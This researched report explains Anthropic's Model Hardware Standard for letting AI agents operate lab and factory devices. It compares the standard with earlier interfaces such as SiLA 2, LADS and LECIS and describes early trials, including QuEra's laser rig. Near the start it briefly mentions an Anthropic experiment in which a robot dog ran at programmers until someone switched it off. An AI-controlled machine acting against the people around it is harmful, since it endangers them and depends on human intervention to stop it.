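# Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard and its move into physical AI and autonomous science

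## What Anthropic announced and how the standard works

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification from the AI company Anthropic for describing programmable devices to AI agents and letting the agents operate them. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Most agents work inside computers, where they write code, search files and run programs. MHS also lets them use microscopes, lasers and robotic arms. Agents can use MHS whether they run on Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text), or on other companies' models.

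On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the standard, giving selected users access before general release. The work began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia that belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). The two organisations already had a partnership under AI@HHMI, a programme the institute launched in 2024. SQ Magazine listed agents that work directly with laboratory instruments among the partnership's aims.

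During development, Anthropic shared MHS with a few laboratories and hardware makers, including the drug company Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the quantum computer maker QuEra. With the preview, Anthropic extended access to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers, while others had to apply and join a waiting list. Several equipment and software vendors announced at the same time that they were adding or testing support for MHS.

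Anthropic's main practical claim is that MHS cuts the time needed to connect the equipment in a laboratory or factory from the typical weeks or months to "hours or minutes". The announcement gives no average and does not specify when timing starts. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the IT firm noze, collects the times that early users reported. At Janelia, adding a camera to a microscope rig that already ran on MHS took minutes. At Carnegie Mellon, writing the drivers and coordinating software from scratch took about eight hours, and a doctoral student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in just under a week. "Hours" fairly describes a small new set-up, while "minutes" fits adding one device to a system that already works. All of these figures come from partners who worked with Anthropic before the launch, and none comes from a laboratory that started with the standard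 alone.

*Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, described MHS as the company's first foray into "so-called physical AI", an industry term for AI that senses or acts on the physical world through machines. The word "first" fits what Anthropic offers to outside users, but it fits the company's research less well. Anthropic had earlier described an experiment in which a robot dog ran at a team of programmers until the organiser caught it and switched it off. The same account mentions Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office.

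### One assay, three machines

Genentech's researchers tried MHS on the BCA protein assay, a standard procedure that measures how much protein a sample contains. A liquid handler, a robot that transfers measured volumes of liquid, puts the sample and a colour-forming reagent into the small wells of a plastic plate. A robotic arm then carries the plate to a plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs. A stronger colour means more protein. The chemistry is routine, but automating it is difficult because three machines have to act on the same plate in the right order, and each can usually be controlled only through its own maker's software.

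Such a machine typically has its own programming interface (API), the set of commands through which other software can operate a device or program. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) pointed out that one instrument may accept only Python code while the one beside it needs Java. The connections vary too. *UniLabOS* (2025), an independent proposal for a laboratory operating system, lists decades-old RS-232 serial ports, GPIB instrument cables, USB, Ethernet and makers' private protocols, often within a single laboratory. Such a laboratory lacks interoperability, the ability of equipment from different makers to exchange commands and data without custom software.

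Laboratories fill the gap by writing drivers, which are software that translates between a computer and a particular device. According to *UniLabOS*, each new instrument often needs a custom driver and fragile connecting code, and this work is a recurring bottleneck for self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

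The Genentech work nearly met that definition. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes a demonstration in which a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and Claude ran it on equipment that had an MHS description. A person had chosen the experiment, but in the protein assay Claude tested different speeds for transferring liquid, evaluated the results and adjusted its settings, which is a small-scale version of the self-driving loop.

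In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, says that scientists had to build a custom integration to make a camera and a microscope stage work together, and that each additional device made the setup more complicated. Connecting the devices for a complex experiment could take weeks. With MHS, Bast says, each device connects once.

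If every pair among n devices needs its own connection, a laboratory has to build n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 3 for three devices and 21 for seven. With a common interface it needs only n drivers, so seven devices would need 7, but the three-device protein assay would still need 3. The formula exaggerates the saving for larger set-ups, because few experiments require every device to exchange data with every other, and many laboratories already run everything from one central program that needs a single connection per device. Those laboratories would benefit only from reusing drivers. A driver that one laboratory writes for a plate reader could serve every other laboratory with the same model, provided that both follow the same standard.

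### From driver to reference file

The central component of MHS is a standardized driver. It communicates with a device through the manufacturer's built-in commands and offers every program and agent the same small set of basic commands, which Anthropic calls primitives. "Read" gets a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one, such as a target temperature.

A driver translates these commands into the ones a device already accepts. A twenty-year-old centrifuge, for example, still accepts only its own commands. Anthropic's announcement describes these as commands that any hardware device can understand, and Forlini repeats this, but taken literally it is wrong. Someone still has to write a driver for each model of device, although MHS makes that work more uniform and an agent can do much of it.

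The number of primitives is slightly unclear. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a technical post about robot software to which Amazon Web Services (AWS) is adding MHS support, lists two, read and write. Anthropic gives the same two as examples but does not provide the full set. Those two could cover much of what an agent needs to do with an instrument. MBF Bioscience, whose ScanImage program runs laser-scanning microscopes, is testing an MHS interface that lets an agent read images as the microscope acquires them, along with each image's region, channel and timing, and monitor the session's progress and health. The agent can also set the scan's geometry, timing and triggers, and choose which channels to record. Even starting a scan could be a write, to a setting that switches the instrument from idle to running, though neither company explains how MHS handles such actions.

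An agent also has to find the devices. The driver presents each one in a standard format, so devices and agents on a network can detect one another without a separate translating program for each combination. The AWS software illustrates how this can work. Robots on its existing network announce themselves and then send regular signals that they are still present, so an agent that joins late can see which machines are there without consulting a central register. In the pre-release version, MHS is another option for running that network, alongside one for machines in the same building and one that goes through the cloud. A programmer can switch between them by changing one setting, without changing the agent's code. Devices on an MHS network can also share their current state, an idea that came from Janelia's microscopes.

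So far this resembles ordinary device software, but the MHS driver also has tags in which users can record, in plain language, facts that no list of commands contains. For example, an agent can learn from an API that a robotic arm accepts a target position, but not how heavy the arm is, which matters for moving it safely. Such facts are usually written in a paper manual or remembered by whoever runs the machine. Users can fill in the tags themselves, or an agent can interview them about their equipment and fill in the tags from their answers.

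The driver generates a reference file from the tags, describing what the device measures, what can be adjusted and which safety limits apply. An agent that has never encountered the device reads this file before using it. According to noze, older standards for laboratory instruments already let two machines exchange data, and MHS is new because its description is written for a language model to read and includes the physical constraints.

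The driver enforces the safety limits in the file whether or not an agent understands them, whereas an agent may overlook other information, such as the weight of an arm, or misjudge what follows from it. TNW gives the example of a vendor that restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI model may move a heavy arm, and SiliconANGLE gives the example of a laboratory that caps the strength of a laser because too much light damages the sample. According to Strands Agents, a device can also have an emergency stop and interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. Agents work within all of these limits and safeguards by default.

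MBF Bioscience gives more detail about enforcement on a microscope. Its driver checks the entire configuration before the instrument is ready to record, and only a deliberately short list of settings can change during a run. The emergency stop goes straight to the hardware instead of queuing behind other commands, and the interface will not operate on a microscope that has not been properly commissioned. These are one company's choices for one product, and the published accounts do not make clear how many of them MHS requires of every driver.

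### An illustration: a heater

The following example is invented, and so is the layout of the file, since Anthropic has not published the real format. Suppose that a laboratory has a small heating block that warms one plate. Its driver generates this reference file:

| Entry | What an agent can do | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Read | Current temperature of the block, in °C |
| Target | Read and write | Temperature the heater should reach, in °C |
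| Maximum target | Read | 80 °C, enforced by the driver |
| Note from the user | Read | "Holds one plate. Keep the lid on above 50 °C or the wells dry out." |

An agent discovers the heater on the network and opens the file. It reads the temperature, which is 22 °C. The protocol calls for 60, so the agent writes 60 to the target. The driver checks that 60 is within the maximum and sends the heater the instruction in the maker's format. The block warms by 2 °C per second, and about twenty seconds later the agent reads 59.8 and goes on to the next step.

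Now suppose the agent misreads the protocol and writes 95. The driver compares 95 with 80, rejects the command, and leaves the target at 60. It does this even if the agent never opened the reference file. The driver can't enforce the note about the lid, however, because it can't detect a lid. If the agent ignores the note, the heater will warm an uncovered plate to 60 °C and the wells will dry out.

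The maximum applies to the temperature the agent requests, not the block's actual temperature. If the sensor comes loose and keeps reporting 22 °C, the heater will keep heating towards a permitted target of 60 °C and pass it. Preventing that requires a separate hardware cut-out. The driver also has no information about what is on the plate, so it would allow 75 °C, which is within the limit but would ruin many protein samples. An enforced limit like this protects the machine and its surroundings from errors that somebody foresaw. The agent and the people supervising it still have to judge whether the experiment makes sense.

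### Three routes to the hardware

Once an agent has found a device and read its file, it can control the device in three ways. It can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to software tools and data. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*, and has since donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The agent can also type text commands at the command line, or write code files that call the drivers through their APIs.

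Anthropic describes MCP as one of three ways to access MHS, and Buntz likewise notes that agents can reach MHS devices without MCP. Under Anthropic's description, a laboratory could use MHS drivers from an ordinary program without running an AI model. Forlini, however, writes that MHS is built on MCP. The relation is easy to get wrong, partly because Anthropic's staff compare the two. Alek Kemeny, a member of its technical staff, told Fortune that MCP was "kind of like the USB for AI to software connection", and elsewhere promised that MHS would do for hardware what MCP had done for software.

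This openness also makes the standard "model-agnostic", in Anthropic's term. Any agent harness, the software that surrounds a model and passes its commands to tools, can connect through these routes, whichever company trained the model. Jonah Cool, who leads partnerships for Anthropic's science work, told Fortune that the company wants scientists to avoid vendor lock-in. However, the published trials feature Claude, so the claim about other models is based on the standard's design, with little public testing to support it.

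Code files matter most for operations that are long or fast. An agent usually reads a result, reasons about it, issues a command and waits for the next result, and each round takes time. Suppose the agent in the heater example has to switch off the heat as soon as the block passes 60 °C. If a round takes five seconds, the block can be 10 °C too hot by the time the command arrives. A short program that reads the temperature ten times a second would limit the overshoot to 0.2 °C.

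An agent that checks the heater once a minute for twelve hours must reason 720 times, and each time costs money and could introduce a mistake. MHS therefore lets the agent chain driver commands, for one device or several, into a file that the computer runs without calling the model at each step. SiliconANGLE notes that such scripts cost less to run than having a model configure the devices every time.

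In one of its own tests, Anthropic says, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out how the controls behaved. It then wrote what it had learned into a deterministic script, an ordinary program that runs without an AI model making decisions. From then on, a single command aligned the laser. Such a script has a further advantage over an agent because engineers can read it before they trust it and it follows the same rules every time.

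noze regards this as the most solid feature of the early trials and finds it in every one of them: the agent produces a program and then leaves. That goes too far. At the University of Washington an agent supervised a qPCR, a procedure that copies a stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and stopped it at the right moment by watching the curves as they rose. The agent's judgement during the run was the purpose of that set-up. Anthropic advertises both ways of working, and they suit different jobs. A script is the better choice when the task repeats and its possible failures are known. A live agent is useful when something may happen that nobody wrote a rule for, as long as it happens slowly enough.

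How slow a task must be for an agent to control it directly may change. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Isola (2026) writes that language models were usually kept from controlling robots directly because they responded too slowly, had a poor sense of space and did not understand physical cause and effect well enough, but that these limitations "are starting to melt away". Faster models would shift some work from scripts back to agents. Scripts would still be useful, since the cost of each round and the value of a program that people can inspect do not depend on speed alone.

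### What remains unpublished

Anthropic described MHS at launch but did not publish it. When noze checked on 29 August 2026, the specification was not public, and there was no licence, written security model, official code repository or conformance suite (tests that would show whether a driver follows the standard). The MHS projects on the code-sharing site GitHub were outsiders' responses to the announcement, and one project's developers said they were building while they waited for the real specification.

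General web and news searches in early December 2026 found no release of any of these, though such searches can miss a quiet publication in a code repository. Anthropic has promised to make the standard open source after the preview, along with guidance on safe use that draws on what the early users found, but the announcement gives no date.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a heater driver that receives a target of 95 must return an error or may silently set 80 instead, which would matter to an agent relying on the driver's response. They also don't know what should happen if two agents write different targets to the same heater, or how the driver checks that a command comes from someone authorised to give it. The specification and the security model would have to answer these questions, and the conformance suite would show whether two companies' drivers handle them in the same way. Without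 that evidence, the word "standard" describes only an intention. The licence would determine who may build and sell compatible products, and on what terms.

Vendors' own MHS products are also still in preview or testing. The AWS software is open source, but only preview participants get the version with MHS support. MBF Bioscience says its microscope driver is still being tested and is not available to customers or partners.

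### The limits Anthropic declares

MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. Kemeny told Fortune that Anthropic is working with many device manufacturers to preload MHS on new products and add it to existing ones. This helps laboratories that are about to buy equipment more than those that must keep using what they own.

A determined laboratory can sometimes get around the requirement. According to noze, the plate reader in the Carnegie Mellon trial had no programming interface, only an on-screen program meant for a person with a mouse, but the researchers still connected it. A connection that depends on a vendor's screen layout is likely to be fragile, though, and a driver built that way can enforce limits only on commands that pass through it.

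The other limit is the model's spatial and physical reasoning. Anthropic writes that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that this reasoning still needs expert oversight. Its example is the protein assay at Genentech, where the protein solutions foamed and bubbles in the wells caused errors that Claude mistook for software faults. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that the fix was to move to a clean well and mix less.

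This doesn't fit well with the announcement's other claim that the reference file gives an agent everything it needs to know to operate a device. A file can describe a liquid handler completely and correctly without covering how a particular protein behaves when a pipette stirs it. After the researchers explained the problem, Claude followed their advice for the rest of the run, and the team turned the lesson into reusable instructions for handling liquids. Writing those instructions took a person who knew what foam looks like, though the next agent to encounter foam at Genentech can start from them.

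## The record of earlier attempts to connect laboratory instruments

Engineers have published standards for connecting laboratory and factory devices since the 1970s, although Anthropic writes in its announcement that "so far there has been no standardized way to integrate them". Large facilities use some of these standards every day, and one, for the size of plastic plates, is nearly universal. Others are public and well designed but are built into few instruments, and at least one fell out of use.

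### Cables, commands and plates

The General Purpose Interface Bus (GPIB), which the engineering society IEEE adopted as a standard in 1975, gave electronic test instruments a common plug, cable and set of signals. A computer could send text to a voltmeter and receive text back, but each manufacturer chose its own commands. In 1990 a group of manufacturers agreed on a common form for these commands, called Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments (SCPI), so that a program could use the same command to read a voltage from different manufacturers' meters.

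Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP* that SCPI does not cover instruments for analytical chemistry or the life sciences. Programs also have no structured way to query a SCPI instrument's capabilities. Zhu and colleagues have a stake in finding such gaps because their paper, which appeared in June 2026, before MHS, proposes its own protocol between AI agents and instruments. That protocol has no implementation so far.

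Particle accelerators and synchrotrons (machines that produce intense X-rays) use a control system called EPICS. Each motor, detector or vacuum pump publishes named values on a network, where any program can read or set them. These operations are close to the "read" and "write" of MHS. At the NSLS-II synchrotron in New York State, according to Zhu and colleagues, 26 of the 28 experimental stations run on Bluesky and Ophyd, two programs that present EPICS devices in a uniform way. Several other synchrotrons have also adopted them. The organisation that runs a synchrotron can impose a standard because it controls all the equipment and keeps it for decades, which is true of few biology laboratories.

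Hospital laboratories also automated early. They run the same few tests on thousands of samples, so a connection between two machines soon pays for itself. *A mobile robot bridging manual and automated bioscientific workflows* contrasts them with small research laboratories, whose procedures vary widely and are often short-lived. Scientific Computing World reports that clinical instruments can already exchange messages with laboratory information systems, a capability that managers of other laboratories have wanted since the first proposals for laboratory automation.

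The most successful standards in the field are those for microplates, which fix a plate's outer dimensions at 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres and the positions of its wells. A robotic arm from one company can therefore put a plate from another into a reader from a third. The standards contain no software, so the arm needs some other way to detect whether the reader's door is open.

### LECIS and its capability file

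From 1990 to 1996 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to add the missing commands through a consortium called CAALS, which planned automated chemistry laboratories as sets of standard modules. The work fed into the *Standard Specification for Laboratory Equipment Control Interface (LECIS)* (1998), published by the standards body ASTM. Its scope note calls the labour of integrating different equipment a primary problem in laboratory automation, the same complaint Anthropic made 28 years later.

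Under LECIS, a central program sends messages to the modules, and each message moves an interaction from one defined state to another. The program gets the details of each module from a "device capability dataset". ASTM defines this as a data file containing everything specific to the module that the central program needs, including what arguments the standard commands take, how long each state is likely to last, and where material enters and leaves. NIST's *Initial CAALS Device Capability Dataset* set out a structure for such files that also covered a device's identity and physical dimensions. A chapter in *Firepower in the Lab* (2001), a book on automation against infectious disease and bioterrorism, describes a companion dataset for whole systems.

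The capability dataset is the closest predecessor of the MHS reference file. Each describes one device, including its commands and physical characteristics, in a file that a controller reads before using the device. The capability dataset had fixed fields because an ordinary program had to read it.

The robotics group at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote, implemented and tested LECIS. ASTM withdrew the specification in November 2009 without a replacement, saying it was obsolete and nobody was using it. OMG's *LECIS*, a version from the software standards body Object Management Group, says that vendors in this market had not been able to agree on a common control standard, which may help explain the lack of use. Researchers at national laboratories had written one, but the companies that would have had to build it into their products had little reason to.

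### SiLA and LADS

Standardization in Laboratory Automation (SiLA) is a consortium that includes some of those companies. According to ISPE, a society for pharmaceutical engineers, SiLA's members are software providers, system integrators, drug and biotech companies, and universities. Its first standard set common commands for laboratory devices, but users often had to supply the drivers. *Automated microfluidic cell culture of stem cell derived dopaminergic neurons* describes a robotic cell-culture system in which every device was connected through SiLA. Where a manufacturer offered no driver, the researchers wrote one using a development kit from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

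SiLA 2 replaced the older technology with web protocols. noze dates it to 2018 and *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* to 2019. Drivers remained a problem, however. In 2020, *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* reported that "almost no devices offer SiLA2 capabilities", so the server's developers had to write a translating program for each type of device. *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* describes the same approach for a system of 48 small fermentation vessels from the German company 2mag. The system accepted only proprietary commands over a serial cable.

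The situation has since improved. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, a 2026 review, describes SiLA 2 as mature, with open-source tools that make drivers easier to write and devices easier to find. Developers had updated one of SiLA 2's libraries two days before noze checked the public code on 29 August 2026.

The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) comes from factory automation. It extends OPC UA, a communication standard shared by industrial machines from many makers, with descriptions suited to laboratory equipment. The OPC Foundation developed it with two German industry associations, Spectaris and VDMA. *LADS*, a white paper for 2mag's customers, now advertises the interface for the company's own equipment. 2mag's bioreactor once needed a translator written by an outsider, but the company has begun to build in a standard. Most of the market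 has yet to adopt LADS. A presentation at a Dutch conference in 2026, reported by the technology trade federation FHI, described it as the solution to the same fragmentation that LECIS was meant to fix.

### Open-source control software

Some researchers didn't wait for manufacturers and wrote shared software that used the commands the machines already accepted. *PyLabRobot* lets scientists program liquid handlers in Python and share the resulting protocols. At publication, it worked with four liquid-handling robots, including popular models from Hamilton and Tecan. A protocol no longer has to use one manufacturer's programming environment, but a volunteer has to write and maintain the code for each machine, and the manufacturer can change its commands at any time.

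Argonne National Laboratory's MADSci coordinates entire self-driving laboratories. *Background on Workcells, Carts, Modules, and Workflows* describes an earlier system from the same group that shows the approach. Its "workcell" has twelve modules, such as a plate sealer, a camera and a liquid handler, on eight movable carts. One text file lists the modules, another gives the steps of an experiment in hardware-independent terms, and a separate file holds the detailed instructions for a specific machine. This standardises the work inside one laboratory, and other laboratories can copy it, but instrument makers are not obliged to follow it.

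### How a device describes itself

The heating block from the earlier illustration, with its 80 °C limit and its note about the lid, is a convenient example for comparing the standards.

In SiLA 2, the heater would offer a "feature", a formal description of one capability. The temperature feature would contain a property for the current temperature, which other software can read once or follow as it changes. It would also contain a command to heat to a target temperature, given as a number. mcroissant explains in *SiLA 2 going fancy with features* that developers can automatically generate the skeleton of the device's software from this description. The heater announces itself on the network, and a scheduling program can then list its commands, start one and watch its progress.

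LADS gives two views of the same heater, according to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*. The hardware view covers the physical object, including its nameplate, its installation date, whether its calibration is valid, and parts such as the lid. The functional view covers what the heater does, through a sensor, a controller and any programs it can run. While a program runs, the device reports the current step and the estimated total time, and afterwards it stores the results with information about the sample. All items of the same type use the same internal names, so software written for a type of temperature controller can find the target temperature on any maker's heater.

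| | SiLA 2 | LADS | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of description | Features made of commands and properties | Typed items in a hardware view and a functional view | Reference file generated from plain-language tags |
| Intended reader | Scheduling software | Laboratory and factory software | AI agent |
| Progress of long tasks | Continuous updates | State, step and estimated time | Unpublished |
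| Facts about this particular unit | Few | Calibration, maintenance, installation | Anything a user writes down |
| Full specification | Public | Public | Unpublished |

Zhu and colleagues argue that all the older standards are flawed because they assume the client knows in advance which command to send. They add that SiLA 2 has no way to express physical safety limits or reserve a device. This criticism of SiLA 2 is too harsh. A SiLA 2 feature can attach a unit and a permitted range to a parameter, so it could express the limit of 80 °C, and one of SiLA's core features locks a device for a single client. SiLA 2 does lack a common way to state how dangerous or irreversible a command is.

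Neither older standard has a natural place for the note about the lid. SiLA 2 descriptions do contain explanatory text, but the feature's designer writes it for a whole class of devices, usually long before a particular laboratory discovers that its wells dry out. An MHS tag lets that laboratory record its own discovery. This is a real addition, though smaller than the phrase "written for a model" suggests, because language models can also read descriptions not written for them. Coscientist, a chemistry system that ran on GPT-4 in 2023, learned to control instruments by reading the vendors' documentation as it worked. Zhu and colleagues note that this method depends on the quality of the documentation.

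Plain language also has drawbacks. A person or a model can interpret "keep the lid on above 50 °C", but an ordinary scheduling program can't, and another laboratory may word the same fact differently. LADS uses fixed names to prevent that. The two approaches can work together because MHS accepts any device with a programmable interface, including a SiLA 2 or LADS connection. An MHS driver could take the commands and units from the older standard and add the local notes and limits. Zhu and colleagues designed their own protocol to wrap SiLA 2 and OPC UA in this way. Anthropic has not said whether MHS will do the same.

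### What a common interface saves

A laboratory with a central scheduler already needs only one connection per device. Ten devices therefore need ten connections, the same as the number of drivers under a common interface, whereas joining them in pairs would take 45 links by the earlier formula. In Argonne's workcell, the central program addresses each of the twelve modules once, although they would form 66 pairs. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes new inorganic materials, has 28 devices of 16 types, or 378 possible pairs. According to Zhu and colleagues, its software uses one hand-written adapter per type, or 16 in all. A common interface would not have reduced that number if the A-Lab had been its first user.

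Reusing drivers avoids more work as more laboratories share them. Twenty laboratories that own the same 16 types of device would write 320 drivers if each wrote its own, but only 16 if they shared them. Zhu and colleagues make the equivalent calculation for software, where five control programs that each need an adapter for ten instruments require 50 adapters, but only 15 if both sides follow a common protocol. These figures hold only if everyone uses the same standard and a shared driver works unchanged in the next laboratory, which depends on firmware versions, accessories and settings. A manufacturer that supports SiLA 2, LADS and MHS separately has to maintain three interfaces for each product, so adding a standard can increase the total work.

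ZEISS's *R&D lab automation at scale* overstates how fast complexity grows in a laboratory without standards. It claims the growth is exponential, but even if every pair of devices needed a link, the number of links would grow only with the square of the number of devices. The article also estimates that the first integration takes comparable effort with or without a standard, and that the savings come later, when the laboratory changes a workflow or adds equipment. ZEISS sells integration services and has a role on SiLA's board, so it would benefit from promising quicker savings, which makes this estimate more credible. If the estimate is right, the short set-up times in the MHS trials owe more to the agent that helped write the drivers than to the standard.

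### Why adoption has been slow

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many laboratory instruments ship with SiLA 2 or LADS. The nearest thing is a set of user ratings from SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, which scores standards from 1 to 5:

| Standard | Adoption | Vendor support | User popularity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microplate dimensions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
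| SiLA | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| LADS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| PyLabRobot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

SLAS does not state how many people voted. The adoption scale runs from "lab only" to "global", so it measures how far a standard has spread geographically. SiLA could have received its 4 even if users on every continent each had to write their own drivers. The vendor support score is more informative because a 3 means that major manufacturers have adopted the standard, while a 5 would mean that all of them had.

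Manufacturers have commercial reasons not to adopt a shared standard. *Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics* (2025), which grew out of a robotics workshop in Yokohama, observes that some of them base their business on proprietary systems and may see no immediate benefit from a universal standard. A company that sells a liquid handler, an arm and the software that connects them gains when customers find it hard to add a competitor's reader. ISPE notes that such systems integrate well with the same supplier's products but poorly with others. The first company to adopt a standard also gains little from it, because no other company's products use it yet.

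The workshop's participants also blamed scientists for being slow to adopt standards for technology that already works. Laboratories keep expensive instruments for many years, and an old machine can't use a new standard until someone writes a translator for it and then maintains it. The ADePT review lists two continuing difficulties: drift between software versions and the work of matching old equipment's data to a common scheme. *UniLabOS* calls the whole burden an "integration tax", and it often falls on a doctoral student who will eventually leave.

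The same command can mean different things on different instruments. Suppose two centrifuges, each with a rotor radius of ten centimetres, accept "set speed to 3,000". On one, the number sets the revolutions per minute, which produces about 1,000 times the force of gravity. On the other, it sets the force as a multiple of gravity, so the rotor spins at about 5,200 revolutions per minute and the samples undergo about three times as much force. Stating units would solve this case, but broader agreement on terms is harder. Zhu and colleagues admit that under their own protocol two laboratories with equivalent instruments could fail to find each other's because they had named the instrument type differently, and that work on agreeing names has not begun. The OPC Foundation has likewise left links between LADS and shared scientific vocabularies for future versions.

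Validation rules discourage some laboratories from changing an approved set-up. Laboratories that make medicines or test patients' samples have to document that their equipment and software work as intended, and check again after significant changes. Installing a new driver can count as such a change. Most academic laboratories face no such rules but have also been slow to adopt standards, which suggests that validation is a secondary cause of slow adoption.

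Machines that exchange data correctly can also fail to pass a sample between them. Argonne's file records its plate sealer's position as the joint angles of one particular robotic arm. If someone replaces the arm or moves the sealer, every command still works but the arm misses the sealer. In the same laboratory's example experiment, the arm has to turn the plate ninety degrees between the camera and the liquid handler. In a doctoral thesis on laboratory robots, Wolf addressed part of this problem with a SiLA feature for handing plates and tubes between machines, and tested it in a working laboratory.

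Materials laboratories do not even have a common sample plate. NIST's 2025 programme description, *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, explains that solid samples come as thin films, bulk pieces or powders, and proposes a family of universal holders for them. Instrument control is only one of the four areas in which NIST wants standards, along with sample handling, data, and the connection of algorithms to laboratories.

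### Was there "no standardized way"?

Anthropic's sentence is literally false, because SiLA 2 and LADS, both public, exist to integrate laboratory devices from different makers, and EPICS has done similar work at large physics facilities for decades. It is much closer to the truth as a description of what most researchers find when they unpack a new instrument. NIST wrote in 2025 that autonomous materials research had no standardised ecosystem and that the change from human to AI operators had produced "fragile hacks rather than robust interfaces". *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from July 2026, also describes the first generation of self-driving laboratories as poorly interoperable, though it counts interoperability as the one concrete advance of the second generation.

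Anthropic also claims that there was no common way for connected devices to share data with an AI agent or let the agent operate them safely. This claim holds up better, because the established standards were written for conventional software. However, the Science Context Protocol, which Zhu and colleagues discuss, was already in use. It extends Anthropic's own MCP and includes drivers for devices from different vendors. Almost three months before MHS was announced, Zhu and colleagues also proposed an "InstrumentCard" that resembles the MHS reference file. The card is a signed description of an instrument's abilities and physical limits, with terms to help an agent match a request. Anthropic did not invent the idea of an instrument description for AI agents, but no earlier version was widely adopted.

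Neither SiLA nor the OPC Foundation appears to have responded publicly to MHS by early December 2026. One reaction came from the developer of a language for robot instructions, whose post on the Open Robotics forum, *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, places MHS at the lowest level, as a standard for drivers and descriptions. Software above it could then check a whole plan before any machine moves. The developer has a product for that higher level, but this account of MHS is consistent with what Anthropic has published.

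Manufacturers can also support more than one standard. An engineer who integrates instruments commented in *Software standards for instrument interoperability* that Tecan had started to build SiLA 2 into its equipment, and Tecan is now among the companies adding MHS.

### What the record can predict

Earlier attempts help identify the obstacles MHS may face, but they can't be used to derive a probability that it will spread. There have been perhaps half a dozen serious attempts, and they differ in too many ways to isolate what decided each outcome. For example, the simple microplate standards succeeded and the more complex LADS has few users, but LADS is also much younger and requires more of manufacturers.

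Earlier attempts show that a working demonstration is weak evidence of later adoption. LECIS addressed a widely recognised problem, used a device file much like the one in MHS, and was implemented successfully at a national laboratory, but eleven years after publication it had no users. In the MHS trials, too, people close to the standard made it work on their own equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a September review of AI agents, proposes a more demanding test that would measure integration time, whether drivers carry over between devices, how well errors are detected and how safely the system recovers, all across independent laboratories. No one has published such a test of MHS.

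MHS also has an advantage its predecessors lacked at launch: AI agents can now do much of the work of writing and documenting drivers. This reduces the cost of drivers and of supporting old equipment, two of the main reasons for slow adoption. It also lets a laboratory connect a device without the manufacturer's help, as long as the device accepts outside commands. AI agents do little to help with validation, and better drivers cannot fix physical incompatibilities, such as a powder sample that doesn't fit a holder designed for thin films.

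Making drivers easier to write also helps the alternatives to MHS. An agent that can write an MHS driver in an afternoon can probably write a SiLA 2 server or a PyLabRobot module about as fast, and both have public specifications or code to work from. If translation becomes easy enough, a laboratory may care less which standard its instruments follow, and manufacturers would then have less reason to agree on one.

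## The measured trial on QuEra's lasers

Most early users of MHS reported how quickly they connected their equipment. QuEra, the quantum computer maker, also measured how well the finished system worked. In spring 2026 it used MHS to give Claude control of a laser test rig worth about $700,000. QuEra published the results on the day MHS launched, in *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* and a press release (QuEra, 2026).

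### Why the lasers have to stay locked

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and QuEra's machines use single neutral atoms as qubits. Lasers cool the atoms, hold them in place and change their state. An atom responds strongly only to light of particular frequencies. *Tailoring Record-Breaking Laser Stability for Coordinating Precise Atomic Dances* (2025), from JILA, a physics institute in Colorado, explains that scientists can detect, trap or manipulate atoms by choosing the right frequency. Even small errors in the laser light matter. Operations on pairs of neutral atoms had a fidelity of only about 80% for years, until physicists worked out in 2018 how much of the error came from laser noise.

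QuEra gives an illustrative tolerance of 1 kHz on either side of the target frequency. Near-infrared light oscillates several hundred trillion times a second, so the laser may stray by only a few parts in a trillion. Vibration and changes in temperature and pressure push it off target all day. A feedback loop corrects this by comparing the laser with a reference, producing an error signal, and adjusting the laser until the signal is close to zero. A laser held this way is called "locked".

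QuEra's titanium-sapphire laser has several controls because no single one is both wide-ranging and precise enough. A birefringent filter makes the coarsest adjustments, an etalon makes finer ones, and a fast piezo, which moves slightly when the voltage across it changes, makes the finest. But the filter and etalon also make the laser settle at certain separate frequencies, called modes, and a strong disturbance can knock it from one mode into another, which is called a mode hop.

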